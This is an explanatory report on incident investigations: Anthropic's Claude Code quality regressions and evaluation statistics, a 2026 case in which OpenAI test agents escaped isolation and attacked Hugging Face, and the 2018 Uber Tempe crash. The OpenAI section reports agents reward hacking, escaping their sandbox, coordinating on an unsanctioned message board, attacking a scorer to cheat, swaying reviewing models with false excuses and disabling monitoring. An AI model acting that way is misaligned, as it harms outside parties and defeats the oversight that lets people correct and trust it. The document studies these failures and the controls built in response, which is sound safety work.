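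The default also can't explain every complaint. On 14 April, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, had written that Claude Code had been sloppy for two weeks even though he had set effort to the maximum. The caching bug was active for part of that time and would fit his description, but nobody has published a diagnosis of his sessions.

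### How many tasks a test needs

Anthropic's main explanation for the missed faults of 2025 was that it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations". A calculation shows how serious that problem is. Suppose the old version of a system completes 70% of tasks, and engineers test the old and new versions on separate sets of *n* tasks each. The number they need is roughly

*n* = 2 × *p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

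where *p* is the success rate and *d* is the drop they want to detect. The figure 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5% when nothing has changed (5% significance). The figure 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a drop of size *d* (80% power). The rest comes from the ordinary standard error for the difference between two averages, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out for language models.

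For a 3-point drop, from 70% to 67%, the formula gives 2 × 0.21 × 7.84 / 0.0009, or about 3,700 tasks per version. For a 0.8-point drop, it gives about 51,000. The second drop is roughly a quarter of the first but needs about fourteen times as many tasks to detect, because *d* is squared.

The smaller drop is relevant to the routing fault. A fault that affects 0.8% of independent requests can lower the overall success rate by at most 0.8 points. If the success rate is normally 70%, the limit is 0.56 points, because some of the affected requests would have failed anyway. An evaluation with a few thousand tasks had little chance of detecting the fault in its first weeks, even if its requests had gone through the faulty routing.

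Running the same tasks on both versions reduces the number of tasks needed, because the same tasks tend to be easy or hard for both. Only tasks on which their results differ help show which version is better. If the results differ on a fraction *f* of tasks, *f* replaces 2 × *p*(1 − *p*) in the formula.

| Drop to detect | Separate tasks, per version | Same tasks, versions disagree on 10% | Same tasks, versions disagree on 20% |
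|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 3,700 | 870 | 1,700 |
| 0.8 points | 51,000 | 12,000 | 25,000 |

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon built a test on this idea in *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026). The test uses only the tasks where the two versions got different results, and measures whether the old version won more of them than chance would explain. They tried it on a small open model that they had compressed to run faster. The model's accuracy had fallen by 0.79 points, and the test gave strong evidence that the damage was real (a p-value of about 0.00002). When they treated the two scores as independent, the error bars were too wide to show the damage clearly.

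How much pairing helps depends on how repeatable the answers are. If every task had a 70% chance of success on every run, two identical versions would disagree on 42% of tasks and pairing wouldn't help. Agents that work for many steps are probably closer to this case than models answering short questions. Repeating each task and averaging the results helps, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that in controlled experiments this can reveal differences several times smaller than could otherwise be detected.

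In practice engineers often have far fewer tasks. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared settings of Claude Code on 45 hard tasks. The current release passed 35 or 36 of them, and a release one year older passed 34. The 95% interval for the older release ran from 61% to 86%, so such a test could miss a decline several times larger than 3 points. Reported error bars can also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, which found that typical evaluation software understates standard errors by 40 to 60%. If the true error is twice the reported one, a test needs four times as many tasks as its designers think.

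More tasks would not have fixed everything. They would have revealed the caching bug only if at least one left a session idle for an hour. Claude also often recovers from an isolated mistake, as Anthropic noted in 2025, so a final score can stay level while users encounter more errors and corrections.

Anthropic had the statistical knowledge. Miller worked there when he published his guide, ten months before the first postmortem. He recommended comparing versions on the same questions and calculating beforehand whether a test could detect the effect of interest. Neither postmortem mentions such a calculation.

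### Whether the lessons of 2025 carried over

Anthropic made three general promises in September 2025. The events of the following spring bear on each of them.

| Promise in September 2025 | What happened by April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluations that better separate working from broken implementations | The regular set showed no decline from the length limit, and a broader set later did |
| Continuous quality evaluations on the systems that serve users | Anthropic quickly ruled out the API and model servers, but its evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems in Claude Code |
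| Better tools for investigating user reports without loss of privacy | User reports were again decisive, and the caching bug took over a week to find |

The similarities between the two episodes could suggest that Anthropic had not learned much from the first. In both, users noticed the decline before the company could confirm it, and the evaluations did not show the problems users described. A full explanation came about six weeks after the first complaints in 2025 and about seven weeks after them in 2026.

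The later faults were in another layer. The 2025 promises concerned the servers that run the models, and nothing in the 2026 postmortem suggests that those servers failed again. Anthropic could rule out the servers "immediately", which may mean that the new checks worked. Nobody outside the company knows how many server faults those checks caught before they affected users. A fair comparison of the two periods should also account for the rapid growth in use.

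The reply is correct about where the faults were, but it points to a different weakness. Anthropic's engineers had learned to test the servers as users reach them, but they did not apply the same idea to the product built on top. The rule could have been to run quality evaluations on the exact version that users receive, in the conditions in which they use it. That would cover both a misrouted request and a session left open overnight. In 2026 Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the public build of Claude Code, which applies the same lesson to the product.

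The lower effort setting was a different kind of problem, because Anthropic's tests had detected the loss in advance. The company misjudged how much users would mind it. More sensitive evaluations would not have corrected that misjudgment, but a trial with a small group of heavy users might have.

### The slow acknowledgement

Many users were angrier about the company's response than about the faults. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some felt "gaslit" because Anthropic's early statements had implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, welcomed the postmortem but called a month's wait "crummy". His team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. He and Anthropic were clearly measuring different things, and nobody can reconcile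 his figure with the 3% in the postmortem without knowing his method.

Anthropic fixed the caching bug on 10 April but did not publish its account until thirteen days later. A company cannot explain a fault before finding it, and a premature explanation could mislead people, but Anthropic had found this one by 10 April. Between those dates, Nolan's first article quoted Cherny's defence of the effort setting, including his point that a pop-up had told users about it, but did not mention the bug. Anthropic had declined to answer her specific questions on the record. It had done somewhat better in 2025, when Willison (2025) quoted notices from its status page, with dates and affected models, eight days before the full postmortem.

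LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) concluded that developers need a signal during an incident as well as a detailed explanation weeks later. Even a message saying "we are looking into reports about long sessions" would have let people start new sessions. Anthropic readily posts such notices when requests fail outright. On 27 November 2026, it posted *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) about a rise in errors, and reported a fix six minutes after its first message. Software can count failed requests automatically, but a poor answer looks like a successful request.

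The silence also led people to suspect that Anthropic was saving computing power. The company denied both times that it degrades models to cope with demand. Yet two of the 2026 changes were designed to reduce the computing needed per task, and Anthropic told Nolan that demand had strained its infrastructure. A commenter quoted by InfoQ called the latency explanation "a convenient excuse" for cutting costs. Neither postmortem can settle what Anthropic's motives were. The denial also covers less than it seems to, because a company can leave a model unchanged and still choose a default that makes it reason less.

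### Privacy against diagnosis

Anthropic's privacy rules restrict when engineers may read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. In 2025 these rules kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults. Laurenzo, by contrast, could search all of her team's session files because they were on her own machines.

Relaxing the rules would speed up some investigations, but it would seriously weaken privacy, because these sessions can contain a company's unpublished code or a person's medical questions. Asking users to submit examples protects privacy better, but the sample is biased because people who quietly give up never report anything. It also leaves customers to do much of the work of detecting problems.

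Anthropic could also compute statistics without letting staff read individual sessions. An Anthropic study of how people use Claude Code applied a privacy-preserving method to about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and examined whether the work succeeded. Spread evenly, that is roughly 57,000 sessions a month, close to the number needed to detect a 0.8-point drop. This would be a rough monitor, because tasks change from month to month and sessions by the same person are not independent. But engineers lacked a comparison between sessions resumed after an hour and other sessions, and this method could have shown them that the resumed sessions were going worse.

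Outsiders can watch for some changes without seeing anyone's conversations. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test that sent tiny requests every hour to 189 model services and recorded the probabilities of the first token. The test found 37 suspected changes over more than four months. This method needs few requests, but it shows only that something changed, and it would miss a fault in Claude Code's handling of old sessions.

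### Staged releases and line-by-line prompt tests

In its 2026 postmortem, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods" for changes that might reduce intelligence. In a gradual rollout, a small share of users gets a change first, and a soak period is a minimum wait before the next group gets it, so that slow faults have time to appear. The caching bug appeared only when work resumed after at least an hour of idleness, so a release that went from 1% to 100% of users in an afternoon would have revealed almost nothing.

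Staged release also helps with overlapping causes if Anthropic runs a separate A/B test for each change and assigns users at random, because the other changes then affect both groups alike. The small group can be about half the size that the earlier formula suggests, because the comparison group is so large that its average is nearly exact. For a 3-point drop, that means about 1,800 independent sessions, provided that the company can tell which sessions succeeded. This condition matters because Anthropic was already releasing changes to small "canary" groups first in 2025, and the faults of that August still got through.

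The promise also has a gap, because it covers only changes that "could trade off against intelligence", and someone has to recognise that risk first. Engineers would surely put a lower effort setting in that category, but they might not have included the caching change, which they saw as an efficiency improvement.

Under the other new rule, Anthropic will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and will keep removing individual lines to measure their effect. Testing a prompt of 100 lines, with 870 paired tasks for each line, would take about 87,000 runs plus the baseline. At 5% significance, there would be around five false alarms if every line were harmless, so engineers have to repeat suspicious results before acting on them. Removing one line at a time can also miss the effect of duplicates. If two lines both instruct the model to be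 brief, deleting either one changes little, so both seem harmless.

Some evidence suggests that staged release has become routine at Anthropic. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes how its engineers made Claude's website and desktop app about three times faster in August 2026, with more than 3,000 changes in two weeks. They put risky changes behind switches that could turn them off, gave the riskiest to employees first, and said that none had caused an incident or a reversal for customers. They also avoided the noise problem by counting processor instructions instead of timing the software, so an automatic check could reject any change that raised the count. The quality of an answer is much harder to check this way because nobody has an equally exact count for it.

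## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face (July 2026)

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past their isolation and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No one had told them to do this. OpenAI took about a week to learn of the break-in, although its staff had seen related behaviour since May.

The main public account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which summarizes a longer technical report that the company released the same day, 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, published their own 91-page report that day, and California sued OpenAI in November. These accounts mostly agree about what happened but differ about why it happened.

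### Two months of warnings

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Most of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public, had a smaller role.

The behaviour began during training. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that on 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because the agent could not access the files. Four days later, another agent left a note in a shared internal service asking other agents for a file it needed. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board for agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart.

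| Date | What people at OpenAI could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The news did not reach the people who later led the July response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the board | On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
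| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brought down the shared service | Security staff repaired it without knowing what the agents had been doing, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the runs and traced the break-in to its own agents |

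The July repair wiped the message board, but the agents had a new one by 8 July. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July.

The June alert was less clear at the time than it looks in hindsight. Agents in a hacking test will do suspicious things, so an alert about suspicious activity does not by itself show that the test has gone wrong. The July repair is harder to excuse. By then, one team knew that agents had reached the internet, and another had traced an alert to the message board. Anyone who knew both facts would have seen that closing one route to the internet was not enough, because any agent that found a new one could tell the others on the message board.

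OpenAI's published statements differ on how far it was at fault. In its summary, the company admitted a lapse, writing that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response. The technical report, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes, uses "could have", which means only that the response might have come earlier.

### Training that rewarded the wrong behaviour

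OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools were missing or broken. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software found a weakness in the test interface, copied the original and received a high reward. OpenAI then searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the research model, and found that this kind of probing and unauthorised messages between agents had both become more common as training went on.

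This is reward hacking, as in the sycophancy case. But the rising rates fit the explanation without proving it, and OpenAI says only that the rewards "may have contributed". A stronger test would be to train the same model without those rewards and run the same evaluation. Researchers have done something similar on a smaller scale in experiments that produce reward hacking on purpose.

Impossible tasks probably made the incident worse. Before it, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as any one of the others (0.93/198 against 0.07/700). The ratio exaggerates the effect somewhat, because an agent that is stuck runs for longer and has more time to find the board. Still,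 OpenAI had trained the research model to be very persistent, and its agents rarely gave up even when a task looked hopeless.

### Isolation that passed its tests

On 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its part in the break-in, it called the test environment "highly isolated". The company had tested the isolation beforehand, but the agents got through it using flaws nobody knew about.

Isolation can pass a test and then fail in use. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent in a thousand finds a way out. A trial with 100 agents has about a 90% chance of showing no escape. In a run with 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one gets out is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. If the agents share a message board, one agent's discovery can let out hundreds, instead of the one or two that would escape if they worked separately. In the actual incident, METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 agents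 on the agents' message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI had also left off many of the safeguards that it uses with its public models. After the incident, it built an evaluation of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the system prompt and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. This comparison is the closest thing to a controlled experiment in the case, but OpenAI changed the system prompt and the software together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

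OpenAI removed safeguards to measure the most that its models could do. That is a good reason to remove refusals, since a model that declines to attack anything reveals little about its skill. But the evaluations could still have been monitored, because a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning and alerts a human doesn't affect the score. OpenAI already ran such monitors on many of its training runs, but not on these evaluations.

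OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the company used what it learned from the investigation to make the monitors better at catching this behaviour. An earlier alert might not have prevented the breach, since the evaluation continued after an alert on 27 June, two weeks before it.

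### Teams with partial views

In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) attributes the missed warnings to how the work was divided. A researcher reading a transcript would have seen odd model behaviour, the security team would have seen suspicious use of credentials, and the people running the shared service would have seen an outage. Each group had a reasonable response to its own problem, but none of those responses was to stop the evaluation.

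The evidence for this explanation is good because it comes from OpenAI's own records and reflects badly on the company. The explanation accounts well for the July repair but is less convincing for the June alert, when responders knew about the message board and still let the run continue. They may have lacked a rule for when to stop it or the authority to do so, or they may have thought the activity was harmless.

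Singh suggests another mechanism, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan described in her study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Engineers judged a series of technical problems to be manageable, and each decision to proceed became a reason to accept the next problem. If this happened at OpenAI, better communication would have helped only a little, because the information would have reached people who were already used to such problems.

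### The case against management

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, blames OpenAI's leaders for the attack. When he sued the company on 16 November, he called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and speed ahead of safety (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He said it was one of 80 known incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times in testing and made only 27 of those cases public, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which cites NBC News. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators details of the rest.

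These are allegations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the 80 cases are OpenAI's own reports of lost control, not confirmed attacks, and that no court has ruled. The total also means little without the number of test runs, since 80 incidents in a thousand runs would be much more alarming than 80 in ten million. Whether the attack was predictable depends on how many of these incidents managers had heard about by early July. They may have known about one in June, when OpenAI's models allegedly obtained non-public data from Australian government websites.

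The company's written policy provides firmer evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which predates the breach, applied its process for assessing severe risks to released models, but to internal models only "in some cases". The research model behind most of the attack was internal. Somebody had decided to treat internal models differently, and neither a software fault nor a misunderstanding between teams can explain that decision.

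Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the lawsuit at a conference in November. Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) reports that he called the incident a complete mistake but rejected the state's description of it. He defended "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems in stages because some risks appear only in real use. That argument is reasonable for products but doesn't fit this case very well, because OpenAI had no plan to deploy the research model and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test.

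At least one insider also blames the culture. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn and argued that AI companies are not nearly careful enough, and that the remedy has to go deeper than particular rules or laws. Mowshowitz quotes him at length in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Culture is the hardest of these explanations to test, because nobody can repeat the summer's events under different managers.

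Most of these explanations can be true together. Training may explain why the agents tried to break in, weak isolation may explain why they succeeded, and the gaps between teams may explain why nobody stopped them. Managers had some control over all three. The evidence is strongest for the missing monitors and the decisions to continue, which OpenAI's records show directly. It is weaker for training, where the company has only a trend and a plausible mechanism.

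### What "rogue" leaves out

Newspapers and some of the people involved have described the agents as going rogue. Singh objects that "rogue" treats the agents' autonomy as the cause and hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions they operated under. Fifteen states took a similar position in the summer. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a model that operated without adequate safeguards or oversight.

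The objection is right about responsibility, but the agents' behaviour still needs explaining. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on. One hesitated until another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, then treated the post as permission. Others saw the same board and declined to take part. An account of only the company's decisions would leave out these differences, which matter for training.

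Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger thezvi cited earlier on GPT-5, argues in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's technical report is too narrow. He says it treats a deep problem as mostly routine, and includes almost none of the agents' reasoning and none of the employees'. Whether the problem is routine is a matter of judgement, but the absence of the employees' reasoning is a clear gap. Allspaw's method at Etsy depended on engineers' own accounts. Without an account from the people on call on 27 June, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the corrective action should be a clearer rule, more authority or better training.

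Forlini noticed that the report also omits the exact instructions researchers gave the agents. The break-in would have quite different causes if the agents had been told to succeed by any means than if they had been told to stop when stuck.

### An outside inquiry on the company's terms

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI let three researchers read the logs only in its San Francisco offices. The company first gave them two days, starting on 29 July, then asked them back twice, for six days in all. Ajeya Cotra of METR said their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over that time. They didn't understand how the agents had organised themselves until the last day.

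The inquiry covered one week, 7 to 13 July, which included the attack on Hugging Face. That week began just after the last of the three missed warnings and ended before the agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought the attack on OpenAI's systems was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether the company was fixing it. According to Singh, the terms also excluded the quality of OpenAI's investigation and of its planned corrections. The inquiry could therefore establish what the agents did, but very little about why people had let them continue.

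The researchers had too little time that week to read all the records themselves. The agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages. At ten seconds each, reading them once would take 194 hours, nearly all the time three people have in six twelve-hour days, and there were also more than a thousand very long transcripts. So the researchers used AI models to read the records. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called these models "very credulous" because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed them.

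Accepting an agent's false excuse is a worse error than a random mistake, because random mistakes tend to cancel out when several models read the same transcript. If all the models accept the excuse, a second reading repeats the error. The usual remedy is for people to read a random sample themselves and compare their results with the models', but six days left little time for that.

According to Singh, METR acknowledged that worry about whether developers would invite future investigations had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its main conclusions. Air accident investigators have less reason to worry about this because the law gives them access.

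The inquiry still corrected OpenAI's account of why the agents broke into Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI had said that they did it to obtain test solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce an answer for any task. Most attacked Hugging Face to learn how the automatic scorer worked, in case it rejected answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's August summary accepts that many agents carried on for this reason. It adds that its own version of the scorer made no such check, which means the agents had nothing to gain from the attack.

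Because the agents were trying to fool a scorer, not to find the answers, guarding the answers better would have changed little. A more sensible design rule is to reward an agent for reporting that it cannot solve a task.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began making corrections before the reports came out. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release, along with stronger isolation and tighter limits on network access. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It expects the monitoring to add about 20% to the computing these models need.

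It also changed how staff must respond to alerts. For the most severe ones, responders have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and they should pause the activity if they can't. This is specific enough to count as a design rule. When responders made the June decision, they had a real alert and had traced its source, so they could not have called it false under the new rule. If it had ranked among the most severe, they would have had to stop the run.

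OpenAI is adding graders to its training that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for help or stopping safely. It is also building exercises that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. OpenAI has the weakest evidence for the causes these changes address, and the changes will take the longest to assess.

### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which called for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a large reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documents would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from older safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier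 AI* (2024) had already proposed it for developing AI models as well as deploying them.

A safety case starts with a claim, splits it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Suppose OpenAI had needed a safety case before it resumed evaluations on 7 July, with the overall claim that the agents could not harm anyone outside the company.

| Smaller claim | Evidence on 7 July |
|---|---|
| The agents cannot reach the internet | They had done so in May, and staff had since closed one route |
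| A monitor will notice if they do | OpenAI's reasoning monitors were not running on these evaluations |
| Somebody will stop the run in time | Staff had received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue |

The safety case fails in every row. But the people who led the July response did not know about the sighting in May, so they might have written "no known escapes" in the first row and approved the restart. People writing a safety case can only use the evidence that reaches them, so the case depends on the same communication that had already failed.

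OpenAI's guidelines address part of this. They call for tamper-proof storage of agents' transcripts, attacks on the company's own defences to find gaps, and automatic pauses, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each safety case, that any one of them could veto the training run, and that their performance reviews would cover the safety case and the response to any incident. All of these managers would still work for OpenAI, which wants to train the model. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

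In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz was unsure the proposal would be enough but thought it would be far better than current practice if the company fully carried it out.

### Whether the corrections held

The first real test of the August corrections came on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models for the second time in three months. Kahn (2026) concluded in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades after July were insufficient.

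The isolation had failed again, this time because of a mistake in the settings, but the monitoring did better. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a monitor detected the incident, whereas in July the agents had been inside another company's systems for days before OpenAI noticed. One incident is little evidence, and a query to a chatbot is much less serious than a break-in, but the difference is in the direction OpenAI had hoped for.

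Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes this as the company's general approach to training frontier models, and says the company should not rely on isolation alone. Removing the connection is a stronger rule than guarding it because it leaves fewer settings to get wrong.

By November, OpenAI had also built a central system that can stop any research task within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Staff must have an approved safety case before they run a model as an agent, and if the system breaks down, it blocks all requests from frontier research until it recovers. The new system also lets the monitor order a stop by itself. This matters more than the speed of the shutdown, because the delay on 27 June came from people choosing not to intervene.

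That makes the monitor a critical component. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Several layers of protection are much safer than one only if they fail independently. An agent that can switch off the monitor before testing the isolation removes that advantage.

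Outsiders may soon be better able to judge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, Apollo Research and two other evaluators will have access to unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This is much more access than six days with one week's logs, though it still depends on an agreement with the company.

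OpenAI has begun to present its own rule as a rule for the whole industry. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed that developers be required to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce it.

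### Similar tests at other companies

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also broken into real systems during tests before release, according to Axios. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes Anthropic's cases to misconfigured evaluations that went back to April. When California sued OpenAI, the company's spokesman said every major AI lab had identified the problem. That would include Google, but the remark is weak evidence about a competitor because OpenAI was defending itself against the lawsuit.

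The shared cause of these cases seems to be that companies assumed their hacking tests ran in a closed environment and did not check this often enough. A suitable design rule would be to try to reach the internet from inside the test environment before every run, and to cancel the run if any attempt succeeds. This would probably catch many wrong settings. It would not have caught the previously unknown flaws that OpenAI's agents used in July, so the shared cause explains only part of that incident. The companies also train their agents in similar ways to persist at hard tasks, and the public accounts give too little detail to separate the effects of this training from those of poor configuration.

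Nobody knows how complete the list is, because companies largely decide for themselves what to report. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duty begins when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never marketed the model that drove most of the attack.

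## Driverless cars: investigation by an outside body

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, can open an inquiry without an invitation, so a company whose car kills someone does not choose the investigator. The NTSB determines the probable cause, publishes its evidence and recommends changes, though it cannot order them. Another federal agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sets vehicle safety standards and can act when it finds a defect. The two agencies' inquiries into driverless cars cover a death in Arizona and a series of illegal passes around school buses.

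### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a main road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. The software was driving at about 45 mph (72 km/h), and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's own records.

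| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
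| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Too late to steer around her; one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Wait ends; alarm sounds; plan for a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected the pedestrian about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and the car needed only 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop. But the software mispredicted her path. It based its predictions on an object's type and past positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. As she kept walking towards the car's lane, the software treated her as something that had just appeared each time it gave her a new label.

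Even if Uber's software had correctly classified the pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. The engineers had not designed it to assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might be crossing. It could infer this only from her movement, and only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did. Uber knew about the hazard. Its training course included jaywalking dummies, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

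### Why the car did not brake

Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake hard for no reason. They therefore limited emergency braking to 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, and limited how quickly it could build up. If avoiding a crash required more than that, the software waited one second to recheck the hazard or let the operator take over, but did not alert her when the second began. If the crash was still unavoidable afterwards, the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

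A rough calculation suggests that the one-second wait mattered less than the limit on how quickly the braking could build up. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the wait began.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened: slight slowing for a planned turn | 39 mph |
| Immediate braking within Uber's limits | about 35 mph |
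| The same, with the faster build-up Uber allowed after the crash | about 23 mph |
| All the braking the road surface allowed, after a 0.2-second delay | about 15 mph |

The calculation assumes she would have been in the same place, although a slower car would have given her more time to get out of the way. If Uber had removed only the wait, the car would still have hit her at close to its original speed.

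The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors. It also specified the pedestrian feature only for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed for most of the approach. But when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the scenario on a test track with a dummy, the car either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

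### Operator, company and state

Video from inside the car shows the operator looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout. She looked up about a second before the impact and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its log shows no such activity.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed three contributing causes at Uber: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and no adequate way to address their loss of attention. It attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

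The evidence against Uber is strong. Its self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Less than five months before the crash, it had begun testing with one operator in each car instead of two. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as Cruise, used two. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage unless somebody had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, retraining nine and dismissing nine. Uber treated them as individual offenders, but finding so many with so little checking suggested that the rule was not working.

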